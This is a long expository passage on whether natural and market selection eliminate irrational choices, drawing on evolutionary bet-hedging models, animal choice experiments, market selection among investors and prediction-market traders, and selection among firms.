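An animal can also harm its own lineage by always making the choice that gives it the most offspring on average. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) gives an example in which animals nest either in a valley or on a plateau. Each generation has a 0.75 probability of being sunny. In a sunny generation, a valley nest produces 3 offspring and a plateau nest produces none, because the plateau is too hot and dry. In a rainy generation, the valley floods and only the plateau nests succeed, again with 3 offspring each.

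A valley nest produces an average of 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 offspring, and a plateau nest only 0.75. To maximize its expected number of offspring, a parent should always choose the valley. But a lineage that always does so dies out the first time it rains. In one of Brennan and Lo's simulations, such a lineage grew from 10 animals to almost 16 million over 13 sunny generations, then died out in the fourteenth.

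A lineage whose members choose the valley 75% of the time grows 2.25-fold in sun and shrinks to 0.75 of its size in rain. Over four typical generations, three sunny and one rainy, it grows by a factor of 2.25 × 2.25 × 2.25 × 0.75, or about 8.54. That is about 1.71-fold per generation, and no other split does better.

| Share nesting in the valley | Growth in sun | Growth in rain | Typical growth per generation |
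|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0 | extinct at first rain |
| 90% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 1.56 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 |

The advantage of splitting disappears if each nest has its own weather. Some nests then succeed in every generation, the lineage grows at the average rate, and always choosing the valley is best. Brennan and Lo conclude that selection favours random choice only when the same event hits everyone. Even then, the 75 to 25 split depends on the extreme payoffs in this example, and other payoffs can favour a different split or none.

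An individual that randomises in this way does not maximise its expected number of offspring, but its lineage behaves like an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of its growth. Whether the behaviour looks irrational therefore depends on whether one measures the success of the individual or of the lineage.

Brennan and Lo suggest that this could explain probability matching, which experimenters have observed in people, pigeons, fish and bees. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 75% of the time should always guess heads. Many people instead guess heads about 75% of the time, so they are right in only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of cases. A bookmaker who pays 1 for each right guess and collects 2 for each wrong one would win an average of 0.125 per toss from them, but lose 0.25 per toss to someone who always guessed heads. So a habit that protects a lineage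 from floods could lose its members money in bets like this one. The model shows only that matching could have evolved for this reason.

Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, describe herders in northern Kenya who prefer mixed herds of goats and camels and shift towards camels as they get richer, even though goat herds grow three times as fast. A household that keeps mostly camels has a nearly 70% chance of lasting over the long term, compared with 0.4% for one that keeps only goats. Price and Jones argue that because a herd or a lineage cannot recover from zero, selection favours agents who give bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. Such weighting violates the independence axiom. But the herders' choice doesn't require it, because an ordinary expected utility calculation would also favour camels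 for anyone who mainly wants the household to survive.

### What animals choose in experiments

These models show that good choices can break the axioms, but not how often real animals break them. In some experiments the animals were very consistent. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) gave males a choice between two females from different inbred lines, each made up of genetically identical flies. They tested all 45 pairings of ten lines, then checked every set of three lines for circles, in which males prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In two runs with one strain of males, 95% of these sets were transitive, and with an unrelated strain 99% were. Males choosing at random would have produced about 75%, since only two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairings form a circle.

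Each male chose only once, so these figures describe groups of males. A group's choices can be transitive when its members' choices are not, or intransitive when its members' choices are transitive, as with the company board that votes in circles. Arbuthnott and colleagues think the group results reflect individual preferences, because two unrelated strains ranked the females so similarly. The evidence that the males chose well is weaker. They tended to mate with the females that produced more offspring, but this pattern appeared only when the researchers excluded one very fertile but unpopular line. The females' own willingness to mate also strongly affected the results.

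*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, also makes mostly consistent choices. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) placed 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish with a different option on each side and counted where they went. The 28 options were various doses of seven attractive chemicals and a neutral solution, and the team tested all 378 pairs. In more than 85% of the pairs, the worms preferred the option that attracted them more strongly on its own.

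But the worms repeatedly showed one cycle, preferring trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Differences between individuals did not explain it, because the few worms that chose trimethylthiazole over diacetyl mostly switched to diacetyl when retested. The cause seems to lie in how the worms sense odors. A moderate background of diacetyl turned their attraction to trimethylthiazole into repulsion, while a background of trimethylthiazole left their attraction to diacetyl unchanged. The worms also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

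Circles like this were rare, making up only 3% of the 243 sets of three different chemicals for which the data were clear enough to classify. The experiment measured movement towards smells, so it does not show that the worms lost any food. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023) used real food and found that worms chose as if they were maximising utility. This test was stricter than checking pairs for circles because it varied the amounts of food as well as the kinds, so it could check whether the worms' choices fitted the rule that more is better. Perhaps the circle of smells harms wild worms too little for selection to remove it, but nobody has measured this.

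Other apparent failures come from how researchers test animals. People can read a description of the options, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them, which can change how hungry it is. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, compare this to a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her choices are reasonable because her appetite has changed.

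Researchers tested the idea on European starlings, which chose between a larger meal after a longer delay and a smaller meal after a shorter one. Both gave 0.5 units of food per second of delay. The researchers then added one of two decoys as a third option, each giving only 0.25 units per second. One decoy offered a large meal and the other a small one, so birds trained with the small-meal decoy ate less overall.

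In one group of six starlings, the researchers did not correct this difference in food. These birds tended to choose the larger meal more often when they had trained with the small-meal decoy, which looks like a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a second group of six, the researchers gave extra food to cancel the difference, and the effect disappeared. In a separate experiment with no decoys, extra food alone changed the birds' preferences. The groups were small and the effect in the first was only marginally significant (p = 0.06), but the three results fit an explanation based on hunger better than one based on a mental bias.

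Hunger may also explain the results of an earlier study of grey jays. Some of the jays had first chosen between one raisin and three, and others between two single raisins. The second group later took more risks to get three raisins, and the experimenter concluded that the earlier options had distorted their judgement. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that the first group had collected about 62 raisins by then and the second only 25. They raise a similar doubt about hummingbirds that changed their preferences when a poor third flower was available, since visits to that flower would have lowered their energy intake.

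Changes in hunger may not explain every inconsistency. Animals may also choose less consistently when a wrong choice does them less harm, and a full monkey loses little by taking the wrong snack. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (2017), monkeys chose between pairs of foods when they were full, slightly hungry or very hungry, and hunger made their choices more consistent. One monkey that had eaten her fill chose in circles several times.

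Some animals do lose food through their choices. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, let starlings choose between two options that delivered food after a delay, one less reliably than the other. The less reliable option gave a signal that showed whether food was coming. The birds could not use this information, but they strongly preferred that option when the signal came straight after the choice, and so they got less food. The preference disappeared when the signal came just before the food was due.

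The preference would make sense for a predator that can abandon a chase and look for other prey when it learns early that the first will escape. A chase that is less likely to succeed but whose outcome is clear early can then yield more food per hour than a safer one without early information. In the laboratory, however, the birds had to wait out the delay whatever the signal showed. A rival that set up the same choice in the wild could exploit them. If no rival does, there is no selection pressure to remove a preference that helps them find food.

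## Investors with mistaken beliefs

Perhaps no rival in the wild exploits the starlings' preference for early information. Investors are more exposed because many professionals make a living looking for other people's mistakes. If pressure from exploiters removes weaknesses anywhere, it should do so in financial markets.

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who push prices away from their true values must buy high and sell low on average, and so lose money. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, quote two economists who took the idea further. Eugene Fama thought that sophisticated traders would recognise when a share was overpriced and might stop a bubble from forming. To explain how such traders come to set prices, Paul Cootner wrote in 1964 that any group that forecast better than average "would accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and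 greater weight". This is the market selection hypothesis applied to investors, and economists relied on it for decades without a formal proof.

### How a mistaken trader loses wealth

Suppose two traders with equal wealth bet on a fair coin every period. One correctly believes that the chance of heads is 0.5, and the other believes it is 0.6. They can buy one security that pays 1 if the coin lands heads and another that pays 1 if it lands tails. Each divides his investment between the two in proportion to his beliefs, which is the best policy for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth.

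The price of the heads security is then the wealth-weighted average of the two beliefs, which is 0.55. If the coin lands heads, each 1.00 that the mistaken trader invested becomes 0.60 / 0.55 = 1.09, while the accurate trader's becomes 0.50 / 0.55 = 0.91. If it lands tails, the mistaken trader's 1.00 becomes 0.89 and the accurate trader's becomes 1.11. So heads multiplies the mistaken trader's wealth relative to the accurate trader's by 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.8. After one heads and one tails, his relative wealth has been multiplied by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, a loss of 4% over two periods. After about 34 periods, it has typically halved.

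The average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1, so his expected relative wealth never changes. But he almost certainly ends up with next to nothing, for the same reason that the lineage in the valley dies out.

The mistaken trader is coherent, so nobody can make a Dutch book against him, but survival in this market also depends on accuracy.

As wealth moves between traders, the price moves towards 0.5. Blume and Easley show that each trader's share of the wealth changes exactly as a statistician's confidence in that trader's belief would change under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. The price therefore responds to new evidence even if no trader changes his mind.

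*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) proved a general version of the result. If traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive in the long run. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this to any economy with complete markets and total resources that stay within fixed limits. Markets are complete when people can trade every risk, as the two traders can by betting on either side of the coin.

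Patience matters because an investor's wealth depends on how much he saves as well as on how well he bets. Economists measure it by the discount factor β, the weight a trader gives to next period's consumption relative to this period's. In the coin example, a trader with a discount factor of 0.95 spends 5% of his wealth each period and invests the rest. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

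survival index = log β − Σ P(s) × log(P(s) / Q(s))

Here P(s) is the true probability of state s and Q(s) is the trader's belief. The sum is the relative entropy, a measure of how far the belief is from the truth, and it is zero only if the belief is correct. A trader whose index is lower than someone else's eventually loses his whole share of the economy. Suppose the mistaken trader is more patient than the accurate one:

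| Trader | β | Belief in heads | log β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.0513 | 0 | −0.0513 |
| Mistaken | 0.98 | 0.6 | −0.0202 | 0.0204 | −0.0406 |

The mistaken trader loses about 2% a period through bad bets but gains about 3% by saving more. So the accurate trader's relative wealth halves about every 65 periods, and the price of the heads security approaches 0.6 even though the coin is fair. The accurate trader has made no error, but he prefers to spend his money sooner, and the market selects against that preference as readily as against false beliefs.

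Blume and Easley show that in an economy that keeps growing, the index falls by the growth rate multiplied by the trader's relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how much a person dislikes uneven consumption. Someone who strongly dislikes it spends part of the expected growth early and so saves less. At 2% growth per period, a difference of 0.26 in relative risk aversion is enough to offset the mistake of giving one side of a fair coin a probability of 0.55. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, likewise finds that even slight differences in preferences can allow an investor with badly mistaken beliefs to dominate the market.

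### Markets where nobody is right

Suppose neither trader in the coin example is right. If one believes that the chance of heads is 0.6 and the other 0.45, the second is closer to the truth and takes all the wealth, so the price settles at 0.45. Had the first trader kept a third of the wealth, the price would have been exactly 0.5, the true chance. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* argues that, in market selection models generally, selecting the most accurate trader stops opposite errors from cancelling out in the price.

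If one trader believes a fair coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads and the other believes 0.4, they are equally wrong and neither is driven out of the market. The first gains wealth during runs of heads and the second during runs of tails. Blume and Easley show that the price in such a market never settles and repeatedly comes close to each trader's belief.

Beliefs can also affect the outcomes they predict. In an example from *Market Selection with an Endogenous State* (Norman, 2020), one trader thinks that state 0 has a 0.6 probability and the other thinks that state 1 does. Whichever state the market as a whole expects then has a true probability of 0.6, so a trader who becomes rich enough to sway the market makes his own belief correct. When Norman simulated this economy starting from state 0, the first trader came to dominate the market after a volatile period, but the second would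 tend to win if it started from state 1.

Some traders who depart from expected utility theory survive without accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley describe work by Scott Condie on ambiguity-averse traders, who consider a range of probabilities and choose the portfolio with the best worst case. If the economy's total output is certain, such a trader can hold a riskless portfolio and refuse every bet, so more accurate traders cannot take his money. If total output is uncertain, he vanishes, because he either misses the reward for bearing risk or bears risk as if he had mistaken beliefs. The first case lacks exposure, one of the six conditions for removing a weakness.

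### When accurate investors lose

A rational investor with correct beliefs can also lose to someone who follows a rule that makes wealth grow faster. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker offers even money. The table compares investors who bet different shares of their wealth on heads each round.

| Share staked | Average growth per round | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|
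| 5% | 1.01 | 1.009 |
| 20% | 1.04 | 1.020 |
| 80% | 1.16 | 0.747 |
| 100% | 1.20 | ruined at first tails |

An investor who cares only about expected wealth should stake everything, and a very cautious one might stake 5%. Both know the true odds and maximise expected utility. But someone who always stakes 20%, perhaps out of habit, accumulates wealth faster than either of them in the long run. That stake follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and is named after John Kelly, who studied it in 1956.

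In a real market, traders' own bets set the prices, unlike the fixed odds in the table. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that the market still favours the rule with the highest expected growth in its share of wealth. Their model assumed that everyone saved the same fraction of wealth. Sandroni let traders choose how much to save, and accurate beliefs were then enough for survival among equally patient traders.

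That result also requires complete markets. Blume and Easley give an example in which two equally patient traders can buy only one asset. The accurate trader knows that it will double his money, while the optimist expects it to triple. Given their preferences, the optimist saves 37.5% of his wealth each period and the accurate trader saves 25%. Both earn the same return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's is multiplied by 1.5 each period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader owns less than 3% of their combined wealth after nine periods.

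The trader with correct beliefs would bet that the return will be two rather than three, but no security lets him do so. Declining to buy the asset would only reduce his savings further. If traders could bet directly on the return, the optimist would lose those bets and be driven out of the market. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that mistaken beliefs can help an investor when they happen to make him save more.

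Even an investor who is learning the truth may learn it too slowly to survive. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, measured investors' performance by their regret, the gap between the logarithm of an investor's wealth and the logarithm of what she would have had with the best fixed portfolio in hindsight. They proved that an investor survives only if her regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some fixed amount. Suppose one investor's regret after T periods is log T and another's is 2 × log T. Both fall behind the best fixed portfolio by less each period as they learn. But the second investor's wealth relative to the first's shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so after 1,000 periods it is a thousandth of what it was at the start.

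In their model, a trader who starts with a short list of theories and updates by Bayes' rule drives out these gradual learners if the true theory is on her list. If it is missing, she settles on the nearest false theory and keeps losing at a steady rate, and the gradual learners drive her out. Small random errors in her updating have the same effect. Bayesian updating, the procedure closest to textbook rationality, therefore wins only when the trader applies it almost perfectly to a set of theories that includes the true one.

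Accurate investors may also die before they profit. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models an economy in which people die and new ones replace them. Investors who are right about the present will become rich only later, so those who grew rich by being right in the past set today's prices. As a result, mistaken investors who would lose everything if people lived forever keep setting prices.

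### Noise traders

Economists use the term noise traders for people who trade on worthless signals as if they were information. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) explained why better-informed investors may not dare to bet heavily against noise traders.

Their model has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend forever. Anyone can exchange the first for one unit of goods at any time, so its price stays at 1. The second is in fixed supply, so its price can move. Investors buy when they are young and must sell when they are old. The noise traders among them misjudge the second asset's future price by an amount that varies randomly from one generation to the next.

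An informed investor who sees the second asset at 0.90 knows that it is worth 1. But she will have to sell it to the next generation, and if they are gloomier still, she may get only 0.80. So she buys cautiously and the price stays wrong. The average price of the second asset is

1 + μb / r − 2γμ²σ² / (r(1 + r)²)

where μ is the noise traders' share of the population, b their average optimism, σ the standard deviation of their errors, γ investors' risk aversion and r the dividend. Suppose half of all investors are noise traders whose errors average zero, with r = 0.05, γ = 1 and σ = 0.1. The price then averages about 0.91, or 9% less than that of an asset with identical dividends. Uncertainty about what noise traders will think next is the only risk in this economy.

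If noise traders are moderately optimistic on average, they hold more of the cheap asset than informed investors do and can earn higher average returns. Higher returns alone do not show that noise traders survive, because the basic model fixes their numbers. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) therefore modelled noise traders who underestimate risk and have no effect on prices. They found that such traders will almost certainly end up with a large share of all wealth.

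Blume and Easley object that if noise traders owned most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes and accurate investors could profit by betting against them. The 1991 model rules this out by assuming that noise traders never affect prices.

They also reject De Long and colleagues' argument that, although any particular noise trader will probably fail, a lucky few will grow rich fast enough to raise the whole group's share. The investors in the table above who stake 80% illustrate the problem. Their average wealth grows by 16% a round, but a typical member loses a quarter of his wealth each round. If a million of them each bet on a separate coin, about 2,400 will still be ahead after 100 rounds, and their winnings will probably make the group richer than a million people who stake 20%. After 1,000 rounds, almost certainly none will be ahead.

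Blume and Easley are right that the group thrives forever only if it has infinitely many members, but the example also shows that a large group can prosper by luck for a long time.

Informed investors face a further limit if they manage other people's money. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny pointed out that clients judge a fund by its recent results. Suppose a manager buys an asset worth 100 for 80 and the price falls to 60. The asset is now a better investment, but her clients see a 25% loss and withdraw their money, so she has to sell at a loss even though she was right about the asset's value. Arbitrage, which here means trading on the expectation that a wrong price will correct itself, can therefore be weakest when prices are furthest from assets' true values.

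Mistaken traders might also survive because accurate ones make trading cheaper for them. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) models a market where disciplined traders profit from the errors of impulsive ones, who in turn benefit when disciplined traders keep prices reasonable. In the paper's main numerical example, the market settles at 37.5% disciplined traders. That share rises only to 62.5% if the extra cost of disciplined trading falls to zero.

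Zhang did not test the model on data, and the types coexist largely because Zhang assumed that each benefits from the other. Blume and Easley had already criticised models of this kind, in which successful types spread according to a formula borrowed from evolutionary game theory. They suspected that economists chose the formula out of habit rather than because it described how investors learn from one another.

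### How fast real markets punish mistakes

Even where the market selection hypothesis holds, it may work too slowly to matter. When Yan puts realistic numbers into his model, he finds that selection against mistaken investors is "excessively slow". The coin example suggests why, since the rate of loss there depends roughly on the square of the error. A trader who believes 0.51 instead of 0.6 has a tenth of the error but loses wealth about a hundredth as fast, so his relative wealth takes about 3,500 periods to halve instead of 34. If he revises his portfolio once a year, his losses over a lifetime will be too small to notice.

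Conditions can change in the meantime. In the Nautilus interview *To Become a Better Investor, Think Like Darwin*, the economist Andrew Lo says markets become efficient if the environment is stable and selection has a long time to work. If a new technology or regulation changes which beliefs are accurate, investors who gained wealth by being right earlier may end up using that wealth to support the wrong prices.

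Prices can improve much faster when traders learn about a specific mistake. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tested this in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), using 97 variables that earlier studies had found to predict share returns. Compared with the period each study covered, trading on these patterns earned 26% less between the end of that period and the study's publication, and 58% less after publication. Some of the patterns were probably flukes, which would explain at least part of the first decline. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

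Publication changed how exposed the pattern was, but about two fifths of the original return remained. The remaining return was larger among shares that are risky or expensive to trade, as limits to arbitrage would predict. The study also measured prices rather than beliefs, and a pattern can disappear because informed investors trade against it, even while the people whose mistakes caused it keep making them.

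Brad Barber and colleagues studied day traders in Taiwan, who buy and sell the same shares within a day. In *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (2014), they found that fewer than 1% could reliably earn a profit after costs. *Learning, Fast or Slow* (2020), also by Barber and colleagues, reports that unprofitable day traders were more likely to quit than profitable ones, so experience removed some of them. However, most day traders lost money, and many kept trading despite a long record of losses.

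One reason may be that real traders do not run out of money as the models predict. In Blume and Easley's model, a trader's wealth includes his future income, and he can bet all of it in advance. A day trader with a job cannot bet his next ten years of wages, so he has new money to trade with each month. Newcomers also replace those who quit. Mistaken traders can therefore lose money year after year without becoming rarer.

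Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, provide newer evidence because their operators record every trade. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) examines 588 million trades, worth $67 billion, on the exchange Polymarket. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the gains. Winners tended to name a price and wait for someone to accept it, while losers tended to accept whatever price was on offer.

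*Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), a discussion with three of the researchers, reports that about 40% of users were in profit. *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 accounts had each lost at least $1,000 since the start of 2025.

This looks like wealth moving from worse traders to better ones, though luck may explain part of it. Akey and colleagues found that a user's results in one month only modestly predicted their results in the next, and they caution that even this modest link may reflect which users remained in the sample.

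Prices can be accurate even when many traders are mistaken. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied the exchange Kalshi in the month before the 2024 US presidential election, its first month of offering election contracts. Users who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the worst returns of any group. Users with more than 5,000 trades had the best returns and accounted for 79% of the volume. Among users with more than 100 trades, the direction of bets was unrelated to how the users' neighbourhoods voted.

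Crane and Strumpf compared forecasts by their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. Lower scores are better. On the presidential race, Kalshi and three other betting markets without tight limits on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while the three leading poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to investing $850 per contract, scored 0.219. Because Donald Trump won nationally and in all seven battleground states, any forecaster who leaned towards him would have done well in all eight contests. The nineteen Senate races Crane and Strumpf examined are a better test, and Kalshi also beat both poll-based models that covered them.

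A month is too short for selection to have reduced mistaken traders' influence. Kalshi's prices were accurate because traders who cared about profit brought enough money to outweigh the others from the beginning. Some of the single-trade users may not have been exploited, since a bet on one's own candidate can be worth its cost as an expression of support. The market did worse where traders bet little money. Kalshi's contracts on 24 House districts attracted less than $250,000 in total, and anyone who believed the poll-based model from the website FiveThirtyEight could have profited by betting against the market's prices.

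## Firms that do not maximise profit

A day trader can cover his losses from his wages, but a firm that keeps losing money eventually cannot pay its suppliers. Economists first made the selection argument about firms, partly in response to what managers told researchers in the 1930s and 1940s about how they set prices. Textbook theory assumed that firms maximise profit, but many managers described using rules of thumb, such as adding a fixed markup to cost. If markets remove firms that fail to maximise profit, the theory could still describe markets correctly even though managers do not make decisions the way it assumes.

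### From positive profits to maximum profits

Alchian made a weaker claim, that a firm needs only positive profits to survive. He argued that "maximise profit" is not even a usable instruction when the future is uncertain, because each action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. A manager may have to choose between a venture with a higher average return and one with a smaller risk of heavy losses, and neither is the profit-maximising choice. To survive, a firm has to do better than its actual competitors but does not have to reach an ideal, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are loafing.

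To show how much selection can do without foresight, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an economist who knows where the stations are could have predicted this without knowing anything about the travellers. He applied the same reasoning to wages. If wages rise, firms that already use less labour now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive. The industry as a whole therefore comes to use less labour, even if every businessman tells a survey that he has not changed his workforce.

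Survival is weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so continue after a thousand years. A firm that has lasted a century may also owe its survival to luck, and nobody can tell whether it does without knowing how many firms started and what risks they took.

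Stephen Enke strengthened the argument in 1951. He wrote that where firms compete actively, only those that come close to the best possible position will survive in the long run. Suppose every bakery in a town makes a loaf for 1.00 and sells it for 1.00, although the best method costs only 0.80. A bakery that cuts its cost to 0.90 can undercut the others, and one that finds the best method can undercut that bakery. Once enough bakeries use the best method, the price falls to 0.80 and any bakery with higher costs makes a loss. Enke concluded that economists could predict the behaviour of such an industry "as if each and every firm knew how to secure maximum long-run profits".

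Milton Friedman made the argument famous in 1953. He compared firms to leaves, which grow densest where there is most sun, as if each leaf had chosen its position to catch the most light. A business whose behaviour happened to match profit maximisation would prosper and expand, even if its managers acted from habit or chance. Other businesses would shrink unless someone kept putting money in. Friedman thought this helped to justify assuming that firms maximise profit. His version leaves out Alchian's caveat that competition can only select among methods that firms have tried. If no bakery tries the 0.80 method, competition cannot bring the price down to 0.80.

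### Objections to the stronger claim

Tjalling Koopmans replied in 1957 that if economists believe in profit maximisation because of selection, they should model the selection process itself. Selection might lead to profit maximisation only in certain circumstances, and economists cannot identify those circumstances if they assume profit maximisation from the start.

Sidney Winter began that work in his 1964 dissertation. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (Winter, 2016), he recalls that his simple models of an evolving industry supported Friedman's conclusion only under assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned, including that firms keep the habits that made them profitable and that profitable firms grow. If a bakery sets its price each January by rolling a die, a good year leaves it with more money but no better pricing rule, so selection cannot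 make good pricing more common. If another bakery has an excellent rule but its owner is content with one shop and spends the profits elsewhere, the bakery will survive but its rule will remain rare.

Winter and Richard Nelson later wrote *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982), which treats firms as having decision rules and capabilities that they keep until a search turns up something better. In one of its models, as Blume and Easley describe it, prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, so one type of firm is always the fittest and selection favours it. But Nelson and Winter also warned that the most profitable rule may depend on market conditions. For example, holding little stock saves money while deliveries are reliable but can be ruinous in a shortage.

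Selection among firms may also be slow or favour weaker firms. The journal introduction *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) describes models by Carroll and Harrison in which competition among organisations takes a very long time to stabilise, and weaker strategies often survive because they gained a foothold early. It also describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's luck persists from year to year and is occasionally extreme. In this model, very good results increasingly reflect luck rather than skill over time, and selection can eventually work against the most skilled firms.

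#### Maximising profit and surviving

A firm whose profits vary by chance may have to choose between paying its owners and protecting itself. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, define profit as the total owners can expect to receive from a firm over its life, with later payments counting for less. Keeping money in the firm insures it against a run of losses but delays payment to the owners. The most profitable policy is to pay out nothing until the firm's reserve reaches a certain level, and then pay out everything above it.

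Under this policy the firm is certain to fail eventually, because its reserve never exceeds the cap. Suppose a firm gains 1 in 60% of years and loses 1 in the other 40%, and the best cap is 3. Three losses in a row will ruin it whatever its reserve, and the chance of that in any three years is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. Its chance of lasting 300 years is therefore less than 0.2%. A firm that starts with a reserve of 3 and never pays anything out has a 70% chance of lasting forever, because its reserve tends to grow until no likely run of losses could exhaust it.

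Owners would get nothing from a firm that never paid out, but a firm can also pay them a steady amount and have a good chance of surviving. If it earns m a year on average with variance s, pays out w, which is less than m, and starts with a reserve of y, then

chance of surviving forever = 1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

A firm that starts with 20, earns an average of 10 per period with a variance of 100, and pays out 5 per period has an 86% chance of never running out of money. If it starts with 40, the chance is 98%.

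Dutta and Radner argue that firms that do not maximise profit can still attract investors, because some firms are more productive than others. If investors can get 10% elsewhere and a firm could return 15%, its manager can offer them 10% and add the rest to the firm's reserve. When new firms of both kinds enter the market every year, the share that maximise profit shrinks towards zero, because every profit maximiser eventually fails while some of the other firms never do. Selection would favour profit maximisers only if anyone could copy the most productive firm immediately and without limit, in which case no firm would have any slack.

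The proof does not show that profit maximisers fail soon, and a firm with a large reserve might take centuries to fail. The model also leaves out takeovers, which Dutta and Radner accept could restrain managers who pile up money. The owners of the failed firms, like the impatient trader in the coin example, have made no mistake by their own values.

#### Prices that change as firms grow

Even without chance, efficient firms can lose to inefficient ones. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models firms that can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. Part of Friedman's claim holds in this model. Among firms with the same technology and equally patient owners, a firm that repeatedly earns less than a profit maximiser loses its whole share of the market. But the firms with the best technologies may not survive, because a firm's growth changes the prices it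 faces.

One of their examples has four firms that turn the same input into two goods, x and y, in different proportions. Firms 1 and 2 are the efficient pair. If 90% of the input goes to firm 1 and 10% to firm 2, together they make more of both goods than firm 3 would, and a different split makes more of both than firm 4 would. Consumers want x and y together, so whichever is scarce becomes expensive. The firm that makes mostly the scarce good then earns a lot and expands, but because production takes time, it ends up flooding the market. If consumers are reluctant enough to substitute one good for the other, prices swing indefinitely.

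The table uses Blume and Easley's outputs with invented prices. In the first year x sells for 2.20 and y for 0.20, and in the second year the prices are reversed. A unit of input costs 1, and firms reinvest everything they earn.

| Firm | Output of x per unit | Output of y per unit | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 2 | Growth over both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (efficient) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2.22 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
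| 2 (efficient) | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 2.21 | 0.69 |
| 3 (inefficient) | 0.90 | 0.15 | 2.01 | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| 4 (inefficient) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.28 |

In Blume and Easley's simulations, firms 1 and 2 specialise, so they lose more in a bad year than they can regain in a good one. Firms 3 and 4 waste some input, but their mixed output protects them when prices swing. When consumers are unwilling enough to substitute, only the two inefficient firms survive. If those two already control the market and an entrepreneur discovers firm 1's better technology, she loses her capital even if she starts with a third of the total capital.

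A merger would solve the problem, because a firm that put half its input into each of the efficient methods would grow 1.66-fold over the two years in the table, faster than any of the four. Investors could also solve it by moving money each year to whichever firm was about to do well, but the model has no capital market. When Blume and Easley add one and give every investor correct expectations, money never reaches the inefficient firms. But investors with wrong expectations may keep such firms alive, and the outcome then depends on selection among investors.

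Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm large enough to influence prices can outlast profit maximisers by harming them more than it harms itself. Suppose two firms each produce 4 units at a cost of 1 per unit, and the price is 13 minus their total output. The price is 5, each firm earns 16, and neither can earn more by changing its own output. If one firm raises its output to 5, the price falls to 4. That firm earns 15, but its rival earns only 12. The rival's most profitable response is to cut its output to 3.5, but it then earns only 12.25, while the aggressive firm earns 17.5.

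### Badly managed factories

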